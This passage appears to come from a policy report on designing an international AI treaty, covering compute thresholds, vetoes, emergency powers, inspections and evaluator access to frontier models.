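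Applying the duty would still be difficult. Inspectors can count the operations in a training run, but would need another measure for thousands of cooperating copies of a model. Scher and colleagues admit that controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training them, and that enforcement could become much harder if a new method needed few chips.

### When a leading state refuses to agree

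When one member of an export-control regime refuses a change, like-minded members can still adopt the same national controls. This had some effect on Russia because the other members made much of the equipment it wanted to buy. It would have less effect on the United States or China, which train leading models themselves. Under the chemical treaty's procedure, the other parties could outvote either country, but the outvoted country might leave, and a compute threshold that did not apply to one of the two main developers would achieve little.

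The hybrid does not remove this problem. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either Council member could let a temporary threshold lapse, which would restore the old, higher one. In Forethought's project, members could outvote any country except the United States, because the other members together would never hold more than 48 per cent of the vote.

Drafters could at least choose more carefully what happens when the parties can't agree. Finke's agreement ends after five years unless the parties extend it, so a state can end the limit by refusing an extension. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has no end date, so a government that wants looser limits must persuade the other Council member. An annex could also tighten limits by default, for example by halving the threshold every six months unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop. A state that disliked the schedule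 would then have to bargain for a slower one instead of withholding its consent. But a state that foresaw this might decline to join, so the first schedule would probably have to be mild.

### When an incident calls for action within weeks

Suppose somebody has used a commercial model to plan an attack on a city's water supply, and several companies are about to release models with the same ability. The cybercrime committee could meet online and publish a statement within weeks, but it could not stop a release. Under the chemical treaty's simplified procedure, the notice period alone normally lasts 180 days. The parties to the biological weapons treaty held a formal consultation in 2022 but reached no common conclusion.

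National governments would probably act first. In June 2026 the US government in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The government did not need a treaty to do this. A treaty body would be useful mainly for getting other countries to take the same step, so that their companies did not take over the market.

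The technical body that Scher and colleagues propose could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour in a training run, and could extend the order to a whole class of runs. This power would help with the next generation of models, but it would not cover models already on sale.

If a state is suspected of hosting a secret project, the draft requires it to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centre. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies to monitor the other. As a last resort, the draft allows a party to sabotage or bomb hardware used to develop superintelligence, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. This is the only drastic power in the draft that a rival could not veto in advance, but using it would be extremely dangerous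 between two nuclear-armed states.

### Where the technical judgement would come from

A treaty body that acts quickly also needs to understand what it is regulating, and most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A treaty body could hire some of them, but their knowledge would soon be out of date, and some might hope to return to their old employers.

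The body could not use test results alone to decide where to set a threshold, since the developer of a better model may simply have used more computation. To check, the body would need to know how much computation and which methods and data the developer used, and companies guard that information closely.

Auditors with black-box access can only question a model as an ordinary user would, while those with full white-box access can also examine its weights and internal activity and train it further. Scholefield and colleagues would give public institutes white-box or intermediate "grey-box" access while a model is still in development. Scher and colleagues would go further, requiring developers to give the technical body supervised access to all training code and data for any training run above 10²² operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run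 in writing, and the body could demand saved copies of the model as training progressed.

Such access creates a problem of secrecy. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that national institutes may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. China and the United States would then have to trust each other's results. To address this distrust, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require the technical body to pass all the information it receives to both governments, unfiltered. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's commitment to protect trade secrets. In another version of the text, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, the international agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. Companies would find that much easier to accept, but governments would have less information to check for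 themselves.

Better hardware might eventually let a company prove how large a training run was without revealing its code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on hardware mechanisms like this, including computation meters on chips, and that none of these mechanisms is yet good enough for governments to rely on. Until the hardware is good enough, inspectors will have to visit data centres.

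The body would also need enough staff. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a US federal framework with compulsory testing by CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, before a company releases a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if testing missed a deadline. An understaffed evaluator would therefore have little effect. A treaty could instead forbid release until the tests were complete, but then an understaffed body could delay every new model.

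Regular reports from companies would reduce the risk that a treaty body learned of a change too late. ARI wants American developers to file confidential reports every quarter on how far AI is automating their research, and to report any material change within four business days. These reports would also be useful for a threshold, since automated research could make training costs fall much faster than before. But the proposal covers only one country, whose government might not share the reports. Companies can also limit what outside experts publish, as Anthropic did with METR's study.

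Even good access may not settle the question, because the tests are unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt's wording can substantially change a model's score, and that testers cannot certify a model as safe. Companies can therefore benefit from any doubt if the body must prove danger, whereas the body can refuse approval when the evidence is weak if developers must prove safety. OpenAI has moved towards making developers prove safety. Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI propozon kufizime për superinteligjencën për të ruajtur kontrollin njerëzor* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The developers would still produce most of the evidence, so the body would need to be able to repeat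 their tests.

### Preventing abuse of emergency powers

A Director-General who can lower a threshold overnight can stop one company's training run and help its competitors. The draft by Scher and colleagues guards against this by requiring the change to respond to a security risk and to expire after 30 days. But it does not limit how far the threshold may move or stop the Director-General from making the same change again once it expires. The Council can recall the Director-General, but only if both members agree, so an official who favoured one of them would be hard to remove.

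A treaty could forbid repeated emergency changes and limit the size of each one. The limit would have to leave enough room to keep up with technology. If the body can lower the threshold by at most a factor *s* each time, and can do so *n* times a year, it keeps pace only if

sⁿ ≥ r

where *r* is the factor by which the computation needed falls each year. With two changes a year, each by no more than a factor of 2, the threshold can fall fourfold, which is enough if *r* is 3 but not if it is 10. With four such changes a year, it can fall 16-fold.

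Proposals to build the rules into chips face a stronger version of the same objection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could enforce new rules without a new treaty, and acknowledges that a global system of them could be seriously abused. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers safeguards including approval by consensus or a supermajority, updates that expire, and a baseline set of rules that also serves as a bill of rights. An ordinary treaty could adopt the last idea and protect, for example, the right to keep using medical models already in service.

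### Persuading states to delegate

Finke expects states to resist an expert council that could decide by itself when to relax a limit. Governments may weigh unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. They would also see the council as a limit on their sovereignty. Under Finke's design, the new organisation would therefore propose conditions, and the parties would decide, or a chosen group of them if unanimity looks impossible.

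An easy exit can also reassure a government. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members could leave soon enough to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice and make the departing state give up or disable all its large chip clusters. These terms would make leaving much less attractive, but they could also deter a cautious government from joining.

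States without a seat on the Council would have the strongest reason to hesitate, because two other governments could rewrite their obligations. Letting all the parties confirm each change would address much of this concern, but a conference of more than a hundred states could hardly do so in 30 days. A temporary change could instead last until the next annual conference, unless a third of the parties objected earlier. It would lapse if the conference did not confirm it. This would give smaller states some influence without letting any one of them block an urgent change.

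### Keeping the rules from loosening

A body that can lower a threshold can usually raise it too, and AI companies would have a lot of money at stake. Finke warns that developers would work hard to meet any condition for relaxing a limit, whether or not they had made AI safer, and that someone who wanted to keep the limit might cause incidents on purpose.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, neither Council member can relax the thresholds alone. But the technical body may exempt activities that the Director-General considers safe, even above the level at which training is otherwise banned, unless a Council member vetoes the exemption. The draft's examples of such activities include medical research and self-driving cars, so a company would have an incentive to describe a general-purpose model as a medical one.

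A treaty could make a threshold easier to tighten than to loosen. The technical body could tighten it temporarily, while only the parties could loosen it permanently, by a large majority. If the body tightened a threshold by mistake, the change would expire without a vote. But once the parties had confirmed a tighter threshold, a minority could block loosening it even after the reason for it had gone. Governments would foresee this, and might agree to a strict rule for loosening only if the first threshold were high.
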